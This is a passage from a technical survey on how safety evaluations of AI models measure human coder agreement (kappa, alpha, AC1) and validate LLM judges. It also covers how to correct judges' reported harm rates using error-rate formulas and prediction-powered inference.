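3. At least two coders label the same sample without consulting each other.
4. The researchers calculate an agreement coefficient from these independent labels.
5. If agreement is too low, they revise the codebook or retrain the coders, then repeat steps 3 and 4 with new texts.
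6. Once agreement is good enough, the coders label the remaining texts. They settle any disagreements by discussion, or a third person decides (adjudication).

The coefficient has to be calculated from the labels the coders assigned before any discussion, because afterwards they agree on everything. Step 5 requires new texts because coders remember the ones they argued about.

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, used this procedure to study how 284 papers on text generation describe their human evaluations. Two researchers tried out the codebook on five papers at a time and revised it after each of four rounds. Three more coders then trained for three weeks. They coded ten papers alone, discussed the differences one-to-one with the lead researchers, and coded five more. On those five, they matched the lead researchers' answers to 81% of the yes-or-no questions,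 with a kappa of 0.51. The questions were mostly factual, such as whether a paper gives the number of annotators, and the coders were used to reading research papers, so agreement would probably be harder to reach on whether a story glorifies violence.

The procedure is expensive. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Who Annotates in NLP?* that coding and adjudicating 72 descriptions of annotation tasks cost about €6,300 in staff time.

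### Kappa, alpha and rare harm

Raw agreement is weak evidence when nearly every text gets the same label, as with Ziegler and colleagues' fan-fiction passages. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the coders would agree if each kept the same overall share of "harmful" labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two coders.

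Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole pool would differ. Alpha works with any number of coders and with missing labels. On an ordered scale, it can treat a 1 and a 2 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

Suppose that two coders agree on 94 of 100 texts. Their kappa still depends heavily on how many of the texts are harmful.

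| | Harm is rare | Harm is common |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say "harmful" | 4 | 47 |
| Both coders say "safe" | 90 | 47 |
| Only the first says "harmful" | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second says "harmful" | 3 | 3 |
| Observed agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Chance agreement | 87% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Alpha | 0.54 | 0.88 |

If harm is rare and each coder labels 7 texts harmful and 93 safe, chance agreement is 0.07² + 0.93², or about 0.87. Kappa is then 0.07 / 0.13, or about 0.54.

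A published kappa depends on the sample as well as the coders. If two coders each label 97% of harmful texts and 97% of safe texts correctly, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree about 94% of the time on any collection. But their kappa will be about 0.88 if half the texts are harmful and about 0.54 if 4% are.

Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) summarises the dispute. Kilem Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement as if coders had assigned all their labels at random. Helena Kraemer and colleagues answer that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the items being rated are nearly all alike.

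For safety grading, the defense of kappa seems stronger than the objection, because a single coder's "harmful" labels really are much less trustworthy when harmful texts are rare and kappa is lower. If half the collection is harmful, 97% of the texts that one of the same 97%-accurate coders labels harmful are in fact harmful. If only 4% of the collection is harmful, that figure drops to 57%.

Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, stays high when one label dominates, and it is 0.93 for the texts with rare harm. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) recommends publishing AC1 or a similar measure alongside kappa. But *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that AC1 can be positive even when coders label at random. Two people who each flagged 7% of texts at random would get an AC1 of about 0.85 on average, so a high AC1 alone is poor evidence that anyone recognised harm.

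Kappa becomes uninformative when the labels in a sample barely vary. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social-media posts about harms from AI, kappa was exactly 0 on some subsets because one coder had given every item the same label. Observed agreement then equals chance agreement, whatever labels the other coder gives. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, kappa was −0.11 on one scale although the raters gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point.

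*Multi-Label Agreement* suggests measuring agreement on the positive and negative labels separately. In the invented example where harm is rare, the two coders together flagged 10 texts, but both flagged only 4 of them. If researchers publish the four counts, readers can calculate this figure and any coefficient they prefer.

Kappa is also imprecise when harm is rare. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.9 for a kappa of 0.54 and about 0.8 to 0.97 for a kappa of 0.88. With a hundred ordinary stories and a handful of harmful ones, researchers can barely tell poor coders from excellent ones. They need a larger sample or one with extra harmful texts, though adding harmful texts will make kappa higher than it would be on the original mix.

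### Thresholds and objections to them

The most common labels for kappa come from the statisticians Landis and Koch. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* lists them as "fair" for 0.21 to 0.40, "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60, "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80 and "almost perfect" for anything higher. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. A score of 0.7, which Landis and Koch would call "substantial", therefore supports only tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard.

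Landis and Koch called their divisions arbitrary. The larger problem is that kappa depends on prevalence, so the coders in the example go from "moderate" to "almost perfect" without coding any better. A threshold also means little unless the researchers say which statistic it applies to. The plan for *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of AI-written reports on humanitarian crises, required agreement of at least 0.7 without naming a measure. All four LLM judges reached 0.7 on raw agreement, but only one reached it on kappa.

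How much agreement is enough also depends on what the labels are for. Labels with a kappa of 0.6 may be good enough to show that one model produces far more harmful stories than another, but not to rank two models whose rates differ by one percentage point. Choosing a threshold before coding starts is still useful because it stops researchers from deciding afterwards that whatever agreement they got was enough.

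### Why human agreement comes first

To validate a grader on short stories, an evaluator needs correct labels for some stories. If two trained coders apply the same codebook and label many of the stories differently, the evaluator doesn't know which labels are correct. A grader that matched the first coder perfectly would do badly against the second, and neither result would show how accurate it is. By this argument, a grader can't be validated on a genre until people can agree on how to label it. For the same reason, Eiras and colleagues had people relabel their storytelling rewrites before attributing the misses to the graders.

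Agreement depends a good deal on instructions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
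| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition was no better than asking for a personal opinion. Comer, Work and colleagues (2021) got a similar result with minimal instructions in *#ContextMatters*. Three raters with similar backgrounds labelled 55 tweets to women candidates in New Zealand that Perspective had scored above 0.9 for toxicity, and their kappa was only 0.22. Since agreement was low even on tweets, the kind of text most familiar to graders, low agreement on fiction doesn't prove that fiction is unusually hard to judge, and the codebook may just not be detailed enough.

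The argument is too strong, though, if coders disagree only because they make independent errors. Suppose three coders each label 80% of texts correctly and half the texts are harmful. Any two of them will have a kappa of just 0.36, but the majority vote of all three will be right about 90% of the time, so the majority labels could still support a rough validation.

Voting can't repair a codebook that coders interpret in different ways, because it picks the more popular interpretation. If half the coders think a villain's racist speech counts as hate speech and half think it doesn't, adding coders will only give a more precise estimate of the split. The agreement coefficient can be just as low when coders make random mistakes, so researchers have to read the disputed texts to find out which problem they have.

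### What high agreement leaves open

Coders can agree because they make the same mistake. Rahman and colleagues tested whether disagreement between two language models, Ministral and Qwen, would expose wrong labels on their 898 GitHub conversations. The models disagreed on 87 conversations, which included only about 5% of Ministral's errors. Their figures imply that Ministral was right on 91% of the conversations where the models agreed and 95% of those where they disagreed, so agreement between the two was not evidence that a label was correct.

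Human coders can also make the same errors as each other, for example when none of them speaks the dialect they are labelling, and still get an excellent kappa. Using coders who know the genre guards against this better than adding more coders with the same gaps in knowledge.

High agreement on ordinary text also doesn't carry over to unusual text. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, one judge's kappa with human labels was 0.76 on reports by professionals and 0.47 on machine-written ones. Another judge's fell from 0.86 to 0.73. Each kappa is based on about 50 items, so the size of the drops is uncertain, but pooling the two kinds of report would have hidden them. In Ziegler and colleagues' work on fan fiction, human labellers also disagreed far more often on passages that people had rewritten to hide an injury.

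Coders can also reach agreement because the codebook gives them an easier question. For example, "Does this story endorse violence?" might become "Does a character commit a violent act without being punished?" Coders would probably agree more, but they would flag many novels that nobody thinks endorse violence.

Mei and colleagues state that their coders gave a paper credit for reporting any information on an item, without judging whether it was sufficient. They therefore describe their results as a conservative picture of the gaps in reporting. An evaluator who similarly narrows the definition of harm should also say so, because the reported rate will apply only to the narrower definition.

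### Disagreement as information

Some researchers object to treating disagreement between coders as a fault. In what Röttger and colleagues call descriptive annotation, coders give their own views, and the labels work like survey responses. They cite research in which young adults and LGBTQ+ people were more likely than others to rate random comments as toxic. In another study, people in eight countries varied widely in how harmful they considered sexually explicit language, but people in every country considered support for mass murder very harmful. A majority vote would erase such differences and could systematically discard the views of the people a text targets.

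Readers bring different expectations to fiction and role-play. Someone who reads a lot of horror may see a torture scene as routine, while another reader finds it gratuitous. Neither has misread the scene, and a codebook that forces them to agree would hide how differently readers react.

A safety evaluation that reports the rate of harmful stories needs a rule for combining readers' judgments. Suppose that five readers each judge 100 stories. All five flag 6 stories as harmful, three or four flag another 9, and one or two flag another 15. The harmful share is 6% if the rule requires unanimity, 15% if it requires a majority and 30% if one flag is enough. Each figure is defensible, but nobody can interpret it without knowing the rule.

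In the alternative, which Röttger and colleagues call prescriptive annotation, coders apply a written policy regardless of their own opinions. This suits a company that has to enforce one set of rules, and outsiders can read and challenge those rules. But whoever writes the guidelines decides whose view of harm counts, and no guidelines cover every case.

A survey of readers also takes many more people than most evaluations use. Röttger and colleagues estimate that getting a representative picture of opinion on each text would take dozens if not hundreds of annotators. One study they cite had 641 annotators, but had them label only 15 texts. With three readers per text, an evaluator can't tell a minority view from a careless mistake.

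Röttger and colleagues don't consider either approach better in general. They criticize datasets whose creators never chose between them, because the labels then represent neither a range of opinion nor a consistent policy. An evaluator can combine the two approaches by reporting a rate under a stated policy and, for disputed texts, the share of each group that considers them harmful.

### What recent evaluations disclose

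Many recent safety evaluations check their LLM judge against human judgments, but the scale of these checks varies widely. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models comply with norms of research integrity. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests for undesirable dynamics in models' replies. *Chain of Risk* (2026) covers safety failures in reasoning models, and *IndicSafe* (2026) covers safety in South Asian languages.

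| Evaluation | Coders | Human-labelled sample | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SciIntBench* | 3 | 997 replies, about 200 for each of five prompt framings | 0.88 among coders |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 6 | 90 replies, two coders each | 0.76 between coders, 0.71 with the judge |
| *Chain of Risk* | 3 | 80 reasoning traces and final replies | 0.71 (reasoning) and 0.74 (replies) with the judge |
| *IndicSafe* | 18 | 3,000 replies, balanced across languages, models and types of harm | 0.64 with the judge |

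The kappas are hard to compare because the samples contain different shares of harmful text. *Chain of Risk* used a balanced sample, which tends to raise kappa. The sampling method matters at least as much as the sample size. *SciIntBench* sampled each framing separately, so it could show that agreement was lowest on covert prompts, for both people and LLM judges. *IndicSafe* used bilingual coders and sampled by language, so it checked the judge on the kind of text the benchmark covers. *CompanionSafe*'s kappa of 0.95, for whole dialogues, also came from text in the register it evaluates.

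Even within one register, a high overall agreement score can hide low agreement on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three LLM judges with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The judges' overall kappas ranged from 0.56 to 0.75. Their kappas on individual criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion or fails to refer the user for help, ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

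A sample for a general chatbot should include fiction, since about a third of the English conversations that Gupta and colleagues studied involved it. A random sample of 300 such conversations would contain roughly 100 with fiction, enough for a separate but imprecise estimate of agreement on fiction. A sample drawn from a benchmark of direct questions might contain no fiction, in which case its kappa would not measure agreement on it.

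Some validations rely on a single human coder. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one researcher checked 132 verdicts by a panel of language models and agreed with 127 (kappa = 0.91). In all five disagreements, the panel gave credit that the researcher would have withheld. The paper notes that with only one coder, a disagreement doesn't show that the panel was wrong, because the coder may be mistaken.

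Reporting is patchy across language research generally. Among the papers Mei and colleagues examined, only 51% of those with more than one annotator reported any measure of agreement. The median evaluation had three annotators and 170 samples, and no paper used a power analysis to choose its sample size. About half the papers described their annotation guidelines. Papers that used people to check LLM judges showed no obvious improvement.

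Mei and colleagues' own paper shows how easy it is to report agreement figures inconsistently. It reports 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.51 on yes-or-no questions in one place, but 73% and 0.54 in a paragraph meant as a template for other researchers.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers gave information about training for only 18.7% of the tasks and about guidelines for 34.1%. Studies that evaluate models consistently disclosed less than studies that build datasets. Unreported steps may still have taken place. The language model also made some extraction errors, although its agreement with the adjudicated labels (alpha of 0.61) was about as high as the human coders' agreement with each other (0.59).

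### Tests of whether a language model can replace a coder

A common argument for an LLM judge is that it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* makes this argument from kappas of 0.71 and 0.76. The comparison can favor the judge if the researchers first average the human scores. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a judge's scores matched the average of three people's ratings better than individual raters matched each other. The paper suggests this is because averaging removes individual noise, which remained when the raters were compared with each other.

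Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a fairer comparison. It needs at least three human coders and usually 50 to 100 texts. With coders A, B and C, it works like this:

1. Set A aside. For each text, measure how well A's label and the model's label each match the labels from B and C.
2. Calculate the share of texts on which the model does at least as well as A, and the share on which A does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
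3. The model beats A if its share is significantly higher than A's share minus an allowance.
4. Repeat with B and C set aside, and correct for running several tests.
5. The model passes if it beats at least half of the coders.

The allowance is there because people cost more than a model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for replacing crowd-workers and 0.2 for replacing experts, so a model can pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. For example, with an allowance of 0.2 and enough texts, a model that does at least as well as an expert on 80% of texts could count as beating that expert, even if the expert does at least as well as the model on 90%.

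The study tested six language models, all now old, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some form of prompt, but success depended on the exact question. In a dataset that rates chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers on ten aspects, every model passed on sensitivity and none passed on four others. The failures tended to be on aspects that call for emotional intelligence or an understanding of context, which a grader of companion chats would also need.

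The test measures agreement with the other coders, not accuracy. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categories such as "harmful" and "safe", a judge that always gives the majority label does best on it. A model that copies the majority therefore gets a perfect score even when the majority is wrong.

All the coders should also label the same texts, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test repeatedly draws a random set of texts with three human labels each, replaces one label per text with the model's, and recalculates alpha. The model passes if the increase in disagreement is reliably no more than 10%. With a standard prompt, 18 recent models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With each model's best prompt, they passed in 95.

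On one image dataset with known correct answers, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Texts rarely come with known correct answers, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that a model shares with the human coders.

When people disagree a lot, a model is unlikely to pass Calderon and colleagues' version of the test, because the remaining coders provide no clear standard to match. In Omar and colleagues' version, the permitted loss grows with human disagreement, and in simulations a model that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend their version only where the human alpha is at least 0.2.

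DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, has an alpha of 0.20, right at that limit. Four models passed when the test used all the raters together. Omar and colleagues then ran the test separately within 13 groups defined by age, gender, education and race. Only Gemma-3-12B, one of the smaller models, passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 failed among Latinx raters.

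## Adapting graders and correcting their error rates

The easiest way to fix a grader that misreads a certain kind of text is to rewrite its rubric. An evaluator who grades crime novels could tell an LLM judge to pass depicted violence and flag only usable instructions. In an earlier case, a shorter, content-only rubric made GPT-4o-mini much less sensitive to text added around a reply, but it left the definition of harm mostly unchanged. A rubric for fiction may have to change that definition, and LLM judges are bad at following definitions that differ from what they learned in training.

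### Changing the definition of harm

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general language models and three guard models as judges. The main dataset holds 779 user requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. People had labelled the topic and severity of each request, so the researchers could work out its correct label under several policies. The standard policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence and hate, and generally treated neutral information as safe. One variant counted every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sex as unsafe. The other counted any mention of the five topics as unsafe, even a question about where to find help.

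On average, the judges changed 5% of their verdicts under the new definitions, though more than 15% should have changed. Their accuracy dropped by up to 15 percentage points, whereas removing the standard policy from the prompt changed accuracy by no more than 2 points. An evaluator who tests a rubric only on ordinary cases could therefore find good agreement with human labels and wrongly conclude that the judge is applying the rubric.

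The judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it had nothing to do with safety. When the policy counted a text as unsafe only if it mentioned a ball sport, most judges graded every text correctly. The others mainly made mistakes on harmful texts that didn't mention a ball sport, which the policy counted as safe. The Claude models got 15% to 35% of these wrong, and two of the three guard models also did poorly.

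Removing the word "safe" from the task helped too. When Alloula and colleagues asked the judges to sort requests into classes "A" and "B", the share of verdicts that changed with the definition more than doubled, although it was still too low. With the standard definition, the neutral labels barely affected accuracy. The researchers conclude that judges have an internal safety boundary that is hard to move. But the A/B prompt also stated the rule for each topic more explicitly, so the neutral labels may not explain the whole increase.

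These results seem to conflict with those of *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, where judges changed far more of their verdicts when the policy became lenient. But that study used only four judges and one change of policy, and a flip rate means little unless we know how many verdicts should have flipped. An evaluator can check a fiction rubric the same way by collecting stories, some of which have different correct labels under two policies, and grading them all under both. If 40% of the verdicts should change and only 10% do, the judge is mostly failing to apply the new rubric.

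Judges also have trouble separating what a text depicts from what it endorses and what it enables. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* gave four models one criterion at a time. On a set of online comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 91% of those with prominent offensive wording, but it also flagged so many mild or incidental uses that its overall accuracy on that criterion was only 57%. When asked about harmful intent, it caught only 25% of the comments that had it. Models often gave a text the same verdict for intent and practical help even when the two criteria called for different verdicts. The reference labels came from applying fixed thresholds to GPT-4.1's scores, so some of the apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

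### Policies with many rules

A detailed policy gives a judge more guidance but also more chances to make mistakes. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 synthetic conversations and paired each with three policies. The first policy has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in total, and the third has about 33 rules written in invented terminology. A model has to list every rule the conversation violates. GPT-5.5 produced exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases with the first kind of policy, 35.3% with the second and 12.9% with the third.

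An exact match is a strict standard, because one mistake among 33 rules counts as a failure. If errors on different rules were independent, GPT-5.5's scores would correspond to about 96% accuracy per rule for the first two kinds of policy and 94% for the third. The drop from 54% to 35% could therefore come mostly from the larger number of rules. Accuracy per rule matters more to an evaluator who only needs to know whether a story breaks one particular rule.

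Some of the errors reported in *SafePyramid* would matter a great deal when grading fiction. Models matched keywords without checking who was speaking or whether the speaker affirmed the claim. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement as the chatbot's own view when the chatbot had denied it or attributed it to someone else. A grader that made the same mistake with fiction would attribute a villain's opinion to the author. Models also applied exceptions too readily when a single phrase resembled the exception's condition. Given a rubric that excuses "violence in a fictional context", a model might therefore excuse real instructions that merely begin with "once upon a time".

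Asking about one rule at a time helped the guard models. With the second kind of policy, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model found the exact list in 2.0% of cases when it read the whole policy and in 42.3% when it judged each rule separately. Giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason also helped, mainly with the more complex policies. Alloula and colleagues told their judges to answer without explanation, so some of those judges might have followed the new definitions better if they had been allowed to reason first.

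Detailed rules can also improve a grader's results on real posts. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models that read both text and images on posts from the social network Bluesky. Adding detailed rules and exceptions to a prompt that had only a short description of each label roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The best model reached an F1 of 0.60 on 1,000 random posts. Only 27 of those posts were unsafe, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better than another. Bluesky's rules mostly narrow familiar categories such as pornography and threats, which may be easier for a model to follow than a rule that classifies a familiar harm as safe.

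### Background information and examples

An evaluator can explain unfamiliar terms in the text to the grader instead of changing the policy. Alloula and colleagues tested this on 194 English requests that mention slang or events from after July 2025, later than most of the graders' training data. A reader would have to know the new term to tell whether a request was safe. Adding a few sentences of explanation raised the graders' average F1 by 0.06, or about 10%. Cohere's Command A gained 0.19, while one of Alibaba's Qwen models did slightly worse than before.

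Explaining regional terms in the multilingual dataset did not consistently help, probably because most judges could already interpret the terms. Judges were more likely to change a verdict when the request contained rare words. Extra context seems to help when it supplies information the judge lacks, such as the meaning of a new insult in a code-switched chat. It is less likely to help with a murder scene, which contains no unfamiliar words. For companion chats, the missing information might be that the user and the character are a couple, but this study did not test that kind of context.

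Worked examples had little effect. Adding two to four correctly labelled requests raised average F1 from 0.68 to 0.71 on the multilingual set and from 0.57 to 0.59 on the new slang, but lowered it from 0.69 to 0.65 on a third benchmark. Mislabelled examples hardly affected most judges. Examples worked better for Majumdar and colleagues, whose best model reached an F1 of 0.59 on random posts, almost the same as with detailed rules. But the examples roughly tripled the time and cost of grading.

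The judges that benefited most from correct information were also the most affected by irrelevant or false information. An evaluator who attaches a plot summary to every chapter should therefore check the summaries, especially if another language model wrote them.

### Training on in-genre labels

If instructions aren't enough, developers can train the grader on labelled texts from the new genre. This has produced some of the largest gains, but it takes a lot of labels. LionGuard 2 and CompanionGuard were each trained on more than 16,000 texts, and CompanionGuard still improved much less on real chats than on simulated ones.

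Choosing texts carefully can reduce the number of labels needed. *Large Language Models as Annotators* (2023) describes a method that picks the new texts a smaller model is most likely to get wrong, has a large language model label them and retrains the smaller model on them. The method improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data in tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. In safety grading, the labelling model might also misread the new genre, so people should check its labels. The selected texts are harder than average, so a separate random sample is needed to estimate the grader's error rates.

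Training a grader for one policy can make it worse at applying another. On Bluesky's random posts, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14, while the general model it was built from had 0.44. Llama Guard still scored lower when given the full Bluesky policy. A grader trained on one publisher's rules for fiction may also need retraining when the rules change, whereas an LLM judge needs only a new prompt, provided that it follows the prompt.

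### From the reported rate back to the true rate

Instead of improving the grader, an evaluator can measure its errors and correct the total. Let p be the true share of harmful texts. The grader catches a share 1 − FNR of the harmful texts and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones, so on average

reported rate = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

Collecting the terms with p gives reported rate = FPR + p(1 − FNR − FPR), and therefore

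p = (reported rate − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator and have used it since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Unlike multiplying by precision, it accounts for the harmful texts that the grader missed.

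The error rates Eiras and colleagues measured for HarmBench's grader show how much register matters here. Suppose a model gives harmful replies 10% of the time, whether it writes plainly or tells a story.

| | FNR | FPR | Calculation | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replies | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.10 × 0.88 + 0.90 × 0.22 | 28.6% |
| Stories | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.10 × 0.64 + 0.90 × 0.14 | 19.0% |

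Both reported rates are far too high, and the stories look a third less harmful than the plain replies although the true rates are equal. Correcting the second figure with the error rates for stories gives

(0.190 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.36 − 0.14) = 0.05 / 0.50 = 10%

With the error rates for plain replies, the result is

(0.190 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.12 − 0.22) = −0.03 / 0.66 ≈ −4.5%

A negative share of harmful stories is impossible, so the evaluator would notice the mistake. It would be harder to spot if 30% of the stories were harmful. The grader would then report 29.0%, and correcting that figure with the plain-reply rates would give a believable 10.6%.

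Lee and colleagues point out that the formula still works if harm is more common in the labelled texts than in the graded ones, so an evaluator can measure error rates on a set with extra harmful stories. The formula does assume that the FNR and FPR are the same in both sets, which Lee and colleagues justify by noting that evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt throughout. But the FNR of HarmBench's grader tripled between the two kinds of reply, even though the grader was the same for both.

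### How many labels the correction needs

The error rates are themselves estimates. Eiras and colleagues based each FNR on 50 harmful texts. For stories, its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 50) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 23% to 49%. The FPR of 14%, based on 50 harmless texts, has a standard error of about 5 points.

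The formula amplifies these errors because it divides by 1 − FNR − FPR, which is 0.50 for stories. With a very large number of graded stories, the standard error of the corrected rate is

√(p² × 0.07² + (1 − p)² × 0.05²) / 0.50

For p = 10%, this comes to about 9 points. The evaluator's best estimate is the correct 10%, but the 95% interval runs from 0% to about 28%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the FPR, because 90% of the stories are harmless. When harm is rare, evaluators should therefore label mostly harmless texts.

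With the same amount of labelling, the evaluator could get a more precise estimate without the grader. If people labelled 100 stories drawn at random from those the model wrote, their count would have a standard error of only 3 percentage points. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a better estimate than human labels alone. By their condition, a judge that is equally accurate on harmful and harmless texts needs an accuracy of about 85% if half the texts are harmful and about 93% if 10% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark where people choose the better of two replies, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

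The same uncertainty makes it hard to certify that a model is safe. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. The test converts the limit into the rate the grader would report for a model exactly at that limit, then lowers this rate to allow for uncertainty about the grader's error rates. Suppose the limit is 10% harmful stories, the grader scores 10,000 stories, and the error rates come from the same 50 harmful and 50 harmless texts. A model exactly at the limit would have a reported rate of 19.0%. To keep the risk of wrongly certifying a model at 5%, the test requires a reported rate below about 11.6%. But even a model that wrote no harmful stories would have a reported rate of about 14% from false alarms, so with this few labels the test can't certify any model.

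### Error rates borrowed from another model

Labelling a separate sample for every model is expensive, but reusing one set of judge error rates across models can make a comparison less accurate than leaving the verdicts uncorrected. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports an example in which Mistral Large marked two language models' answers to biology questions as right or wrong. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero by a wide margin.

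The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Youden's index, 1 − FNR − FPR, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by this index, so a small value magnifies any mismatch between the borrowed error rates and the true ones. Fiedler recommends publishing the index for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models.

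A low value of the index is only a warning sign. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the index did not clearly differ between them, but using the same error rates for both still produced a false lead for Qwen. An evaluator comparing a model that answers in character with one that answers plainly should expect at least as much trouble, because the answers differ in register as well as in the model that wrote them.

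### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoids estimating the FNR and FPR separately. People label a random sample of the texts, and the grader scores both the sample and all the rest. The difference between human and machine labels in the sample then corrects the machine's total:

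estimate = machine rate on the rest − (machine rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

Suppose HarmBench's grader flags 19% of 10,000 stories. In a separate random sample of 300, it flags 60 (20%) and people judge 33 to be harmful (11%). The grader's rate is 9 points too high in the sample, so the estimate for the whole collection is 19 − 9 = 10%. This method requires no assumptions about how the grader works or how accurate it is.

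A poor grader can still make the estimate less precise. With the error rates for stories and a true rate of 10%, the 300 human labels alone have a standard error of 1.7 points, while the combined estimate has one of 2.3. A later version, PPI++, fixes this with an adjustable weight λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula, which can be rearranged as

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (machine rate on the rest − machine rate in the sample)

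Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves the grader out. Any weight fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate even if the grader is biased, and a well-chosen weight makes the estimate at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) extends the idea to a judge's full set of probabilities instead of its single verdict.

In the example, the best weight is about 0.29, which reduces the standard error from 1.7 to 1.6 points. The grader's 10,000 verdicts are then equivalent to about 50 extra human labels. If the grader had an FNR and FPR of 5% on stories, they would be equivalent to more than 400. The method therefore saves more labour when the grader is more accurate on the genre. In one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' applications, showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 labels with the help of an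 image classifier and 449 without it.

The main assumption is that the labelled sample comes from the same collection as the graded texts. The following table shows what happens if it doesn't. The true rate is 10% in both the plain replies and the stories, and the grader reports 19.0% for the stories.

| Correction | Using labelled stories | Using labelled plain replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 19.0% |
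| Multiply by precision | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Error-rate formula | 10.0% | −4.5% |
| Prediction-powered inference (λ = 1) | 10.0% | 0.4% |

*Expected results with very large samples, calculated from the published error rates of HarmBench's grader.*

Prediction-powered inference would not reveal in this case that the wrong sample was used. Its estimate of 0.4% is a possible rate, and its confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample.

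Evaluators can correct some mismatches between the labelled and graded texts by reweighting. If fiction makes up 5% of the labelled texts and 35% of the graded ones, they can give each labelled story seven times its normal weight. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this works if the two sets differ by a known covariate shift. Reweighting can't help if the labelled set contains no fiction or if the stories need a different definition of harm. If the set contains only a handful of stories, weighting them heavily would make the estimate imprecise. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) notes that existing versions of prediction-powered inference lack a general solution for covariate shift and proposes new estimators for it.

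It is usually simpler to draw the labelled sample from the outputs under evaluation. An evaluator who wants separate rates for fiction, role-play and plain answers needs enough labels from each. Splitting 300 labels evenly gives each register 100. If the true rate in a register is 10%, an estimate using only those labels has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

### Sending doubtful texts to people

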